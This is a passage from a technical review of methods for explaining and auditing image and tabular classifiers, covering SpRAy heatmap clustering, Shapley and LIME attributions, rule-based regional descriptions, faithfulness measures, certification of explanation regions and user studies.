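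The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained the classifiers' scores using layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes the output score backwards through the classifier, dividing it at each step in proportion to what each part contributed. The result is a heatmap of each pixel's share of the score.

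Their method for finding groups of heatmaps, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of the class and shrink it, here to 20 × 20 values.
2. Link two heatmaps if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, where k is the logarithm of the number of images.
3. Form the matrix L = D − W, where W_ij is 1 for linked heatmaps and 0 otherwise, and the diagonal matrix D contains each heatmap's number of links.
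4. Compute the eigenvalues of L and use them to choose the number of clusters.

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. Real groups usually have a few links between them, so their eigenvalues are only close to zero, and the number of eigenvalues before a large jump suggests the number of groups. The experiments used a normalised version of L so that classes of different sizes were comparable.

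For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse images formed four clusters. In one, the heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, and in another they highlighted hurdles and other parts of the riding environment. In the remaining two, the classifier relied on a source tag, a line of text naming the website the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse images had such a tag. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag from an image, and it classified a picture of a sports car as a horse when they added the tag.

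The network's heatmaps for the same class formed a single dense cluster, as did the images. Whether predictions of one class are made for several different reasons therefore depends on the classifier as well as on the images.

SpRAy's clusters also showed that the network sometimes relied on the padding added to make images square when it recognised aeroplanes. In aeroplane images, this padding mostly continued the blue of the sky. People had missed this when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

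The class average still has some use despite these results. The average heatmap for horses already showed high relevance in the bottom left corner, where the tag usually appears. However, an average cannot show which images depend on the tag.

Clusters also do not correspond exactly to reasons. SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, so it produces two tag clusters that differ only in whether the photographs are portrait or landscape. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reduces this problem for brain scans by first fitting all heatmaps to a standard brain template, but no such template exists for photographs of horses.

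Lapuschkin and colleagues also sorted the images by what they show rather than by the predicted class. An analysis of horse images would leave out the sports car with the added tag, even though it is in the classifier's decision region for "horse".

### A repetition with known groups

The horse images had no labels for the cue each prediction relied on. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested SpRAy on data where they knew which images contained a misleading cue. They trained a separate network for each data set, computed attributions in its inner layers and clustered them within each true class. Most of the data sets had 1,000 images for training and validation. In the "balanced" versions below, each class had 490 images with its usual cue value and ten with the other. In the "one-sided" versions, class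 A was split evenly between the two cue values, and only class B had a group of ten.

The table shows how many of the images that SpRAy assigned to each group had the right cue value. The cue was background brightness for Squares (artificial images of a small square), watermark opacity for Smiling (faces), a hospital's colour tint for Camelyon17 (tissue samples) and size for Follicles (ovarian follicles).

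| Data set | Class A, cue value 0 | Class A, cue value 1 | Class B, cue value 0 | Class B, cue value 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, balanced | 100% | 100% | 82% | 99.8% |
| Squares, one-sided | 99% | 98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Smiling, balanced | 99% | 20% | 58% | 99% |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 71% | 65% | 99.8% | 82% |
| Follicles | 87% | 76% | 63% | 97% |

The network trained on the one-sided Squares data is similar to the loan classifier. It was supposed to judge whether the square was dark (class A) or bright (class B), but a dark background was also strong evidence for class A. On balanced test data, it correctly classified only 12% of the bright squares on dark backgrounds, compared with about 87% of the other images. It therefore seems to have predicted class A when it detected either a dark background or a dark square on a bright background. Clustering the attributions within class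 A separated the two backgrounds almost perfectly.

The method worked much worse with more complicated cues. For the balanced Smiling data, SpRAy placed 30 images in a group that should have had ten, and only six belonged there. It found no usable groups for the one-sided Smiling data or for either version of a fifth task, recognising blond hair, where the cue was gender.

Delzer and Bender drew even the successful groupings by hand, on two-dimensional plots and after trying many settings, because automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels. They doubt that someone who did not already know the cue could have found the same groups. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) notes that a person has to decide whether an unusual cluster represents a valid or a spurious strategy, although ranking clusterings by how well they separate can help.

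SpRAy may have found a reason for the network's predictions even where its score in the table is low, because the labels record which cue an image contains, not which cue the network used. In the blond hair data, SpRAy often grouped images by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar, which happened to occur in only one class. The networks may have used these features, but the study has no labels to check this.

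### Class first or reason first

Both studies split the data by class and then looked for different reasons within each class. Splitting first helps in practice because a source tag on a fifth of the horse images is easier to find among horses than among photographs of 20 kinds of object. Delzer and Bender also point out that a misleading cue for one class may be a valid reason for another. A comparison of images with and without a cue should also stay within one true class, because otherwise the result also reflects legitimate differences between classes that happen to go with the cue.

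The loan classifier gives another reason to start with the class. The table shows how much of the scatter in all eight applicants' Shapley values we remove by splitting them into two groups, either by predicted class or by employment.

| Attributions | Grouping by class | Grouping by employment |
|---|---|---|
| With their signs | 46% | 0% |
| Absolute values | 0% | 67% |

If the attributions keep their signs, the best division into two groups is by class, because local accuracy makes the attributions sum to 1/2 for every approval and −1/2 for every denial. A method meant to group cases by reason can therefore end up recovering the predicted classes. Using absolute values reveals the role of employment but discards the direction of each effect. If we split by class first, we can keep the signs, and the best division within each class is then by employment.

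Splitting by class and then by reason gives the groups {110, 111} and {011, 001} among the approvals, and {100, 101} and {010, 000} among the denials. Splitting by employment and then by class gives the same four groups, but the first split already gives a simple rule for each half of the applicants. With the class first, the reader has to compare {110, 111} with {100, 101} to see that income decides the outcome for salaried applicants. Splitting by class first therefore seems a reasonable default for finding hidden cues, provided that one then compares groups across classes.

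Neither study tested the reverse order, so the evidence does not show which order is better in general. An experiment to settle this would need two kinds of classifier with known rules. In the first, each class would have its own cues, like the source tag for horses. In the second, one feature would determine which other feature matters on both sides of the class boundary, as employment does. Delzer and Bender's groups could serve as a template, but the experimenters would first have to confirm that changing each cue changes the prediction.

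Both orders should then use the same explanations, automatic clustering and the same number of final groups, with cues ranging from rare to common. Each description should be tested on how well it predicts which changes to a new input reverse its class. Prediction fidelity alone would not be enough, because both descriptions might predict the original classes equally well. Class first would probably do better on the first kind of classifier, especially with rare cues, and reason first on the second. If class first did equally well on both, there would be little reason to start with anything else.

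## Whether matching the predictions shows the same reasons

Most of the studies above judge a description by its prediction fidelity, or by a related measure such as the F1 score of its rules. Critics object that these scores compare only outputs. A description can match the classifier's predictions on many inputs and still be wrong about its decision logic, meaning which features the output depends on and how.

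The loan classifier provides a simple case. Suppose we describe approval without using employment:

| Approve exactly when | Inputs with the wrong class | Prediction fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| I = 1 | 001, 010 | 6/8 |
| G = 1 | 101, 110 | 6/8 |
| I = 1 and G = 1 | 001, 110 | 6/8 |
| I = 1 or G = 1 | 010, 101 | 6/8 |

The classifier approves everyone who has both a high income and a guarantor, and denies everyone who has neither. For applicants with exactly one of the two, the class depends on employment, so a description that ignores employment gets half of them wrong whatever it predicts. The four descriptions make the four possible guesses for these applicants, which is why they tie. They contradict one another, and fidelity gives no reason to prefer any of them.

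### Two explainers, one network

The same thing happens with trained networks. CFIRE builds its rules from the features that a local explanation method marks as important, so its rules can change with the method. For one network trained on blood donation data, Müller and colleagues obtained these rules:

| Local method | Rule for "did not donate" | Rule for "donated" | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | total amount 250 to 4,250 | last donation 1 to 4 months ago, total amount 1,250 to 8,500 | 0.899 |
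| Integrated gradients | last donation up to 23 months ago, first donation 2 to 98 months ago | total amount 4,625 to 8,500 | 0.895 |

The time since the last donation, which the data set calls "Recency", appears only in the rule for donors in one case and only in the rule for non-donors in the other. (Elsewhere the paper prints an F1 score of 0.835 beside the same LIME rules. This is probably a copying error, because that score and the precision next to it match an entry for the iris data.)

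Part of the contrast may come from the way CFIRE draws its boxes. Each interval is the range of the inputs in the box, so an upper limit of 23 months doesn't mean the network's output changes there. But the two sets of rules treat some people differently. For example, neither LIME rule applies to someone who first gave blood five years ago, last gave ten months ago and has given 6,000 in total, while both of the other rules do.

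Müller and colleagues also compared the methods across all their networks. No method produced a usable description for four of the 700. Of the other 696, only 120 had one method that was best on F1 score, precision, coverage and size at once. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by sampling, was best in 52% of those 120 cases, integrated gradients in 27% and LIME in 21%. These results alone do not show that the methods disagreed about the reasons, since a method can do better on coverage and worse on size.

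Another of their measures is more relevant to whether the reasons are the same. For each test input that the rules classify as the network does, it gives the share of features in the applicable rules that were also important in that input's own local explanation. The table shows F1 scores, with this share in brackets.

| Data set | KernelSHAP | LIME | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| breastw | 0.97 (0.87) | 0.95 (0.35) | 0.91 (0.49) |
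| breastcancer | 0.89 (0.88) | 0.82 (0.31) | 0.88 (0.98) |
| spambase | 0.83 (0.73) | 0.83 (0.47) | 0.87 (0.99) |
| wine | 0.66 (0.96) | 0.70 (0.93) | 0.40 (0.98) |

On breastw, the rules built from LIME predict the network almost perfectly, but only about a third of the features they use were important in the local explanations. On wine, the rules built from integrated gradients use features that were important in the local explanations, but they predict the network badly. How well rules predict the network is therefore a separate question from how well they preserve its local explanations. Even if every feature in the rules were important in the local explanations, that would be evidence about the network only if those explanations were correct.

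### Functions with known answers

*Regional Explanations* tests whether local explanations are correct by applying them to functions whose relevant features are known. The first is the six-feature function described earlier, which equals X₁ + X₂ or X₃ + X₄ depending on the sign of X₆. The second has the same structure but uses ten features and adds squares and square roots. In the third, which is built from products, X₃ determines whether X₁X₂ or X₄X₅ counts, and X₈ determines whether X₆X₇ or X₉X₁₀ counts.

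At each input, the relevant features are those in the active part of the formula. If there are k of them, the test takes the k features with the largest attributions and counts how many are relevant. LIME and the Shapley values explained the function itself, not a model trained to imitate it, so a badly trained model cannot have caused their errors. The table gives the share of chosen features that were relevant, averaged over 50 runs. We calculated the last row ourselves from the number of candidate features.

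| Method | Sums | Squares and roots | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| Random choice | 40% | 33% | 50% |

On these figures, Shapley values do no better than chance. This reflects a real weakness, which *Regional Explanations* proves can occur in any function that is linear within each of several boxes. When X₆ is negative, only X₁ and X₂ matter, but the Shapley value also averages over cases in which X₆ is unknown and the other half of the formula might apply. The exact values are therefore ¾x₁ and ¾x₂ for the relevant features, and ¼x₃ and ¼x₄ for two features that have no effect in that region.

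The size of the failure is much less certain. These values favour the relevant features by three to one. If we rank X₁ to X₅ by them, about 80% of the features in the top two places are relevant, not 41%, so the test that was run seems to differ from the one described. The paper's text also gives 66% as the highest score for LIME and Shapley values, but no score in its table is above 53%.

Another problem with LIME is that its explanations depend on the chosen neighbourhood size. On the German credit data, halving the neighbourhood's width changed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

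The scoring leaves out the features that switch between formulas, such as X₆, because these could count as important everywhere. But X₆ has the same role here as employment has in the loan classifier, so a method could score 100% while giving X₆ no weight. The test also ignores the direction of each effect. Two of the three functions are sums within each region, which suits R-LOCO, and its lead is smaller on products. *Regional Explanations* warns that a true explanation is hard to define outside such settings.

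### The influence of distant inputs

Suppose the bank stops lending to unsalaried applicants but keeps its rule for salaried ones. The classifier still approves applicant 110 for the same reason, that she is salaried and has a high income. But her Shapley values change from 1/4, 3/8 and −1/8 to 3/8, 3/8 and 0, because the reference includes unsalaried applicants.

*VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this effect with synthetic patients in three groups of 1,000, 5,000 and 5,000. In the first data set, the outcome is X₁ + 0.2X₂ for everyone. In the second, the third group follows a formula in which the effect of X₂ depends on X₁. The explained prediction is for a patient at the centre of the first group, whose formula is the same in both. From the first data set to the second, the SHAP value of X₁ rises and that of X₂ changes from positive to negative, while LIME's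 attributions stay about the same. Neural networks and the exact formulas give similar results, so training errors are not the cause.

Their own method, VARSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but replaces v(T) with a local variance:

v(T) = the variance of f when the features in T keep their values in x and the others vary around x.

The variation follows a normal distribution centred on the input, so distant groups have almost no influence. A feature is important if fixing its value makes the output vary less. For a linear model in which feature i has coefficient w_i, the size of the attribution is w_i² times the variance of feature i in the neighbourhood. Squaring removes the direction of the effect, as it does in R-LOCO. The method also needs the output to vary near the input, so if we explain the predicted class and the neighbourhood does not reach the boundary, every feature receives zero.

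A local explanation can still be wrong. For the function |X₁ + X₂| with an irrelevant third feature, LIME assigned that feature a substantial share of the attribution near X₁ + X₂ = 0, while SHAP and VARSHAP assigned it almost none.

Gajewski and colleagues also cite a theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) that SHAP and integrated gradients can give arbitrarily different attributions to two models that behave identically near the input. Whether this is a defect depends on what the attribution is for. A Shapley value with this reference explains how an applicant's result differs from the average result, and that average changes when the bank changes its rule for other people. The value is misleading only as an account of the rule that applies to her, but a regional description needs such an account.

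### Whether inputs with the same explanation share a prediction

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that do not require a known true explanation. For an input x:

- consistency is the probability that another input has the same predicted class as x, given that it receives the same explanation;
- sufficiency is the probability that another input has the same predicted class as x, given that the explanation of x applies to it.

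The difference matters when several explanations apply to one input. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph as savannah, Dasgupta and colleagues require every photograph with a zebra to get that label, even those for which the explainer gave another reason. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the whole explainer.

Estimating consistency from a sample involves comparing each input with the others that received the same explanation, so it works only when several inputs share an explanation. Estimating sufficiency requires a way to check whether an explanation applies to an input, so *DISCRET* (2024) reports sufficiency only for explanations in the form of rules. For a single rule, sufficiency equals precision.

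Both measures help detect explanations that do not determine the prediction. But because they compare outputs, a misleading explanation can still score 1. If two inputs have the same Shapley values, local accuracy guarantees that they have the same output. Exact Shapley values therefore always have a consistency of 1, including those that credit a salaried applicant's guarantor. Likewise, "if S = 1, I = 1 and G = 0, approve" has a sufficiency of 1 although the condition on G is unnecessary.

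A correct explanation can also score badly. R-LOCO gives all salaried applicants the same explanation, in which income matters and the guarantor does not. Half of these applicants are approved and half are denied, so the consistency is 1/2. The measure penalizes any method whose regions contain more than one class.

Dasgupta and colleagues point out that the results depend on the distribution of inputs. The rule "if S = 1, approve" has a sufficiency of 1/2 over all eight loan applicants, but 1 among applicants whose salaries always come with high incomes.

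### Assigning the blame

Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that most tests of local explanations cannot show whether a poor score is the fault of the explanation or the model.

Deletion tests can make a correct explanation look wrong. For example, an explanation may correctly mark a bird's body as important to an image classifier. If we cover the body and the classifier still predicts a bird, the explanation looks wrong. But the altered image is unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's answer may be arbitrary. Retraining the classifier on altered images avoids this problem, but then we are testing the explanation on a different classifier.

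The value that replaces a deleted feature also matters. Gajewski and colleagues compared eight versions of SHAP, LIME and VARSHAP on three data sets, using three measures of faithfulness based on such replacements. KernelSHAP with a reference drawn from the data had the best average rank on all three measures. On the variants labelled "black", which presumably set deleted features to zero, it ranked last on two of the three and near the bottom on the other. The deletion test in *Regional Explanations* compares predictions with the true outcomes, so if the classifier makes mistakes because it relies on a feature, deleting that feature may reduce the error and make the feature look unimportant.

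Training a model on synthetic data with a known rule does not remove the difficulty, because the model may have learned a different rule. Delzer and Bender's image data had this problem. Akhavan Rahnama considers it more reasonable to test explanations on models simple enough to give the true explanation directly, such as logistic regression. He concedes that success on these models may not carry over to complex ones.

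In regional descriptions, the step that combines the explanations is a third possible source of error. R-LOCO's results on products show how to isolate its effect. R-LOCO found 94% of the relevant features when given the true regions but only 67% when it used its own, so most of its errors came from the grouping.

### How much fidelity guarantees

Defenders of prediction fidelity can reply that it avoids the blame problem. A description is supposed to reproduce what the classifier does, right or wrong, so any disagreement counts against the description. Anyone who can query the classifier can check fidelity. High fidelity is also necessary, because a description that assigns an input a different class than the classifier does cannot be right about how the classifier decides that case.

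If a description has perfect fidelity over the whole feature space, it also captures the classifier's decision logic as defined here. The two are then the same function, so their outputs depend on the same features in the same way, though they may compute that function by different internal steps. The dispute is therefore about descriptions that make errors and about untested inputs.

We can check directly whether a description with errors predicts what happens when one feature changes. The eight loan applicants form twelve pairs that differ in a single feature, and the class changes in six of them.

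| Description | Prediction fidelity | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four without S | 6/8 | 6/12 |
| Approve exactly when S = 1 and I = 1 | 6/8 | 8/12 |
| The full rule | 8/8 | 12/12 |

This test breaks the tie in favour of a description that mentions employment. The other four do no better than always answering "no change".

Fidelity does limit how badly a description can do on this test. Suppose the features are binary and we measure fidelity over all combinations, weighted equally. Each input then belongs to one pair per feature, and with two classes, a description misjudges a pair only if it is wrong about exactly one of the two inputs. A description with fidelity 1 − ε therefore misjudges at most a share 2ε of the pairs for any one feature. With ε = 1/4 the limit is one half, which the four descriptions without S reach for every feature. With a fidelity of 99% the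 limit is 2%.

High fidelity over all combinations of feature values is quite strong evidence about the classifier's reasons, but weak evidence about rare ones. A feature can be missing from a description with 99% fidelity even if it reverses the class in 2% of the pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. An auditor who suspects that ethnicity decides one case in a hundred has to change that feature and query the classifier.

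### Tests to add

The most useful addition is a test that changes a feature in a new input, queries the classifier and compares its output with the one the description predicts. The results should be reported separately for each feature. Changing several features together would also test interactions. The altered inputs should combine feature values that could occur together in reality.

We can test a description on inputs that ordinary samples miss by withholding a whole region while building the description and querying the classifier there afterwards. Suppose that in the bank's records every salaried applicant has a high income and no unsalaried applicant does, so only 000, 001, 110 and 111 occur. The descriptions "approve exactly when I = 1 or G = 1" and "approve exactly when S = 1 or G = 1" both then have perfect fidelity on training and test records, but each is wrong about two of the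 four missing combinations. If a method such as CFIRE has no rule for the withheld inputs, that is a gap in coverage, not a wrong prediction.

Testing a method on classifiers with planted rules would show whether it can recover the right reasons at all. We can write such a classifier as a known function, or train one and confirm by interventions that it follows the intended rule. Some of the rules should contain a switch like employment, and the scoring should include it. Running the combining step first with the true local effects and then with estimated ones would show whether the method fails at estimating the effects or at combining them. A method that works on planted rules may still fail on a large network, so a description of the network also needs to be tested with the interventions and on the held-out regions.

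## How many regions a faithful description needs

Optimists expect a few regions to be enough to describe most classifiers, and several earlier results support them. Five proxies from ExplainReduce matched 500 local models, CFIRE used between 4 and 35 rules on the data sets listed above, and GRANITE removed about nine tenths or more of the disagreement on the bicycle data with at most eight regions. Sceptics expect any description short enough to read to be false in places.

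Both can be right, because the number of regions needed depends on how well their shape suits the classifier. Two rules describe the loan classifier exactly, but a classifier with a diagonal boundary is much harder to describe with rules of this kind.

### The cost of the wrong shape

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the unit square and the classifier gives the positive class whenever x₁ is greater than x₂. We want to describe this class with k upright boxes of equal width. Each box stands on the bottom edge of the square and fills a strip of width 1/k up to some height. The true boundary rises by 1/k within the strip, and the best height for the box is halfway up this rise. The box then wrongly includes a small triangle on the left and misses one on the right. Both triangles have two sides of length 1/(2k), so each has an area of 1/(8k²). With 2k triangles, the total error is

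2k × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

Five boxes therefore leave an error of 5%, and we need 25 to reduce it to 1%. Varying the widths lowers the error only slightly, to 1/(4k + 2). If the boxes must not contain any negative inputs, as with rules built from sufficient reasons, they have to stay below the diagonal, and we need 49 to reach 1%.

But the single condition "x₁ is greater than x₂" describes the class without error. *Proper decision trees* (2025) makes the same comparison for decision trees. Trees that test one feature at a time can only form boxes, so their boundaries look like staircases, and trees that test weighted sums of features are often smaller and more accurate. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard even when each test uses only one feature, so a description may be long only because the search missed a shorter one.

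Weighted sums also cannot represent every classifier. For example, no single weighted sum with a threshold reproduces the loan classifier. Between them, the approved inputs 110 and 001 have one salary, one high income and one guarantor, and so do the denied inputs 010 and 101. Any weighted sum therefore gives the two pairs the same total, so it cannot put both approved inputs above a threshold and both denied inputs below it. The best rules of this kind, such as "approve if S + 2I + G is at least 3", get seven of the eight inputs right.

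When boxes don't match the shape of a condition, describing it takes more of them as the number of features grows. Suppose the condition is that x₁ exceeds the average of x₂ and x₃, with inputs spread evenly over a cube. If we cut the ranges of x₂ and x₃ into m parts each and use one box per combination, the error is 1/(6m). Reducing the error to 1% then requires m = 17, or 289 boxes, compared with 25 for the two-feature condition.

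The number of boxes also depends on where the inputs lie. If x₁ and x₂ are within 0.05 of each other for every input, almost every input is close to the boundary, and we need about 260 boxes for an error of 1%. The number grows without limit as the inputs move closer to the diagonal.

*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) proves a general result about this dependence. It considers decision trees whose tests come from a fixed set of simple conditions, and measures a tree's complexity by its depth. Every combination of a two-class classifier and a set of conditions falls into exactly one of three cases:

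- Trees cannot approximate the classifier to arbitrary accuracy.
- They can, but the required accuracy alone does not limit the depth they need, because some distributions of inputs always need deeper trees.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

With tests on single features, the diagonal belongs to the second case and the loan classifier to the third, since a tree of depth two describes it exactly. The theorem rules out a classifier whose trees must grow slowly as we demand more accuracy, with a limit on that growth that holds for all distributions. This supports the optimists when the conditions suit the classifier, although the fixed depth could still be too large for a reader. In the second case, a short description that works on one sample may need many more regions when the inputs change.

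### How far one explanation reaches

If no local explanation holds for more than a share m of the inputs, covering all of them takes at least 1/m explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies this share, defining a local explanation as a region around an input together with a simple classifier that should match the original one there. An anchor is a box with a single class, and a gradient is implicitly a linear classifier in a small ball. Shapley values do not fit the definition because they have neither a region nor a classifier. The local loss of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region on which the two classifiers disagree.

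One of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples shows how small the regions can become. The data lie on three concentric spheres that are close together, with a third of the data on each. The classifier gives one class to the middle sphere and the other class to the inner and outer spheres. They prove that if a linear classifier is used as the explanation within any ball that contains a point of the outer sphere, either its local loss is at least 1/6 or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features.

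Since the outer sphere holds a third of the data, covering it with explanations whose loss is below 1/6 takes at least 3^(d−2) of them for d features. That is 6,561 for ten features and about 387 million for twenty. The classifier is simple, since the distance from the centre determines the class, but the number of explanations grows exponentially because linear pieces have to describe a curved boundary.

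Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect gradient explanations of images to have the same problem. A map of the important pixels in one photograph implies a linear classifier that would hardly work for any other photograph. They argue this from published examples and do not measure it.

### Checking explanations without queries

Small regions also make explanations hard to check. Suppose a bank gives every applicant a decision and an explanation, and the applicants suspect that some explanations are made up. They pool what they received and hand it to an auditor, who cannot query the classifier about other inputs. The auditor wants to estimate the share of explanations whose local loss is at least some threshold γ.

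The main theorem relates this task to the explainer's locality λ, the share of the data in its smallest region. It holds for any auditing procedure and almost any distribution of inputs. For each λ, there are a classifier and an explainer such that the auditor's estimate is wrong with a probability of at least 1/3 if the number of pooled cases is at most

n = c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances allowed in the estimate, and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, the required number of cases grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The explainer in the proof is no more complicated than an anchor, since it uses boxes with a single class.

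We can check an explanation of a region only against other cases in that region. The rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" applies to a quarter of all loan applicants, so among 20 applicants we expect about five test cases. In the example with the spheres and twenty features, a region contains at most one in 1.16 billion inputs, so the auditor will almost certainly never see a second case in it.

A second theorem shows that about 1/λ cases are also enough, apart from factors that depend on the tolerances. The auditor splits the data into two parts and uses the decisions in one part to check the explanations in the other. Descriptions with a few large regions therefore need fewer cases to check. If a bank published ten rules, each covering a tenth of its applicants, a few hundred decisions would be enough to expose a seriously wrong rule.

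The lower bound is a worst case, and many explainers will be easier to audit than the one in the proof. It also applies only to auditors without further access to the model, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an effective auditor would need more. They also stress that passing their test is necessary but not sufficient for trusting an explanation.

### Certifying a region with queries

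An auditor who can query the classifier can search for where an explanation stops matching it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) do this in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* for any explanation that predicts an output, such as LIME's linear model. They define the explanation's fidelity at an input as 1 minus the difference between its output and the classifier's score. They then search for the largest cube around the explained input in which fidelity never falls below a chosen threshold θ.

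The algorithm tests a cube with up to Q queries, then tries a larger cube if it finds no violation and a smaller one if it does. The simplest version draws the queries evenly from the cube. An adaptive version concentrates them around the points where fidelity has been lowest so far, which helps when there are thousands of features.

The guarantee is probabilistic. Suppose the lowest fidelity in a cube is at least ε below θ, and let p be the share of the cube where the fidelity is within ε of this minimum. If Q queries are sampled uniformly from the cube, the probability of wrongly accepting it is at most e^(−Qp). For 10,000 queries and p = 1/1,000, this bound is about 0.005%. For p = 1/1,000,000, it is 99%, so the guarantee is nearly useless against such rare failures. Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate p from the same queries because its true value is unknown.

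In one test, the score has a slope of 1 in each of d features and the explanation has a slope of 0.75, so their outputs differ by a quarter of the sum of the features. With θ set to 0.75, this difference must not exceed 0.25 in either direction. The sum must therefore stay between −1 and 1, and the largest cube extends 1/d from its centre along each feature. For ten features that distance is 0.1, and with 10,000 queries per cube, uniform sampling and the adaptive version both found it on average over ten runs. A third version returned 0.117, so it accepted cubes that were too large.

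The optimal cube is itself tiny. The score has this slope wherever all features are between −2 and 2. With ten features, we calculate that the explanation is accurate enough for about a fifth of this zone, but the largest cube contains less than one ten-trillionth of it. The cube is therefore small more because of its shape than because the explanation applies to a small region. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) uses boxes with a separate interval for each feature, so a box can be long along features that matter little. The paper also shows that misleading explanations can be recognised by their much poorer regions.

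On real data, Dhurandhar and colleagues found that LIME's explanations usually held over larger regions than SHAP's. SHAP typically matches the classifier exactly at the explained input but becomes inaccurate closer to it, while LIME may fit less well at the input and better around it. Sometimes LIME's fit was below the threshold even at the input, so its explanation had no region.

They also reused LIME explanations on HELOC, a home-loan data set with 23 features. Their method needed about one explanation for every ten applicants to cover the data, and reduced the number of queries by 80%. However, they counted an applicant as covered if the most important 60% of her features were within the cube, even if the rest were not. Many covered applicants may therefore lie outside the certified region, although the explanations were still accurate enough for most of them. For a bank with thousands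 of applicants, the method would greatly reduce computation but still leave hundreds of explanations, which is far too many to read.

### What readers learn from a few explanations

In one of three experiments testing LIME's explanations with people, Ribeiro and colleagues asked participants recruited online to choose between the earlier classifier of posts about Christianity and atheism, which relied on message headers, and a version trained without many of the misleading words. The original was more accurate on test posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Each explanation method was tested with 100 participants, who each saw explanations of six posts with at most six words per explanation. With every method, participants usually chose the classifier that was more accurate on the new web pages, and they did best with LIME explanations selected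 by submodular pick.

In another experiment, participants improved the worse classifier by marking words it should not use. Ten people each produced a modified classifier in the first round. In each of two further rounds, five new people worked on each classifier from the previous round, producing 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose more with submodular pick than with random selection. Participants took an average of 3.6 minutes per round.

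The third experiment used a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained to use snow as evidence of a wolf. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 12 named snow as a possible cue after seeing ten predictions, and 25 did so after seeing the explanations. The number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. There was no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow by looking at the same images again.

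All three tasks involve finding a feature that the classifier should not use. Predicting what a classifier will do is harder. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested whether people without technical training could learn a model's overall behaviour from SHAP values. The model was a random forest that predicted the risk of loan default from seven features. Participants saw 16 loan requests at a time, with each feature value coloured by its attribution, and could load more requests or create their own.

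The researchers then asked eight questions. Six were about the predicted risk of a new request, with five ranges to choose from, and two were about which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk.

| | Supervised by a moderator | Online, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40 | 107 |
| Correct answers out of eight (guessing gives 1.86) | 2.85 | 2.66 |
| Self-rated understanding after using the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.75 |
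| The same after seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Participants who lowered their rating | 63% | 72% |

The participants beat chance by only about one question, and most had overestimated what they had learned. In the online group, seeing the results significantly lowered the ratings, but writing down how the model worked and taking the test did not. Everyone saw explanations before taking the test, so the study does not show how much the explanations helped. A participant could also have guessed from general knowledge that a bad credit record increases the risk. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) avoids this problem by asking people to predict how an AI would classify time series for which no domain knowledge is available.

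These findings support combining explanations, since the participants had to do the combining themselves. But a combined description can create false confidence. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) tested people on what an explanation stated and on what it left open. Explanations that were easy to understand could lead them to draw overconfident conclusions about what was left open. A reader who sees only the rule "if S = 1 and I = 1, approve" may likewise assume that everyone else is denied.

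### Predicting a classifier from rules

The earlier user studies of MAME, GIME, explanation maps and GloVE had 5 to 30 participants. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) had 340, but its descriptions were surrogates fitted to the whole classifier, not combinations of local explanations. The classifiers were neural networks that used six features to predict either the quality of wine or whether a mushroom was edible. Some participants saw a small decision tree, others saw the weights of a linear model, and a third group alternated between the two. Each participant predicted the network's class for 40 inputs, sometimes with the description visible and sometimes from memory, and received feedback after each answer.

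With the tree visible, participants predicted 78.7% of the mushroom cases and 74.8% of the wine cases correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and following the tree exactly would give 90%. From memory, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both data sets. The weights were easier to remember, and participants using them from memory predicted 72.3% of the wine cases correctly. But with the weights visible, participants predicted only 65.6% of the mushroom cases correctly. Bin Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the more nonlinear relationships in the mushroom data, so here too the right form of description depended on the classifier.

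The participants also had to change one feature of an input so that the network would classify it differently. On the wine data, they succeeded in 43.6% of cases with weights and 26.8% with rules, but the difference on the mushroom data was not significant. Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning and found that larger changes worked better, which suggests that the network's class often did not change at the thresholds given in the descriptions.

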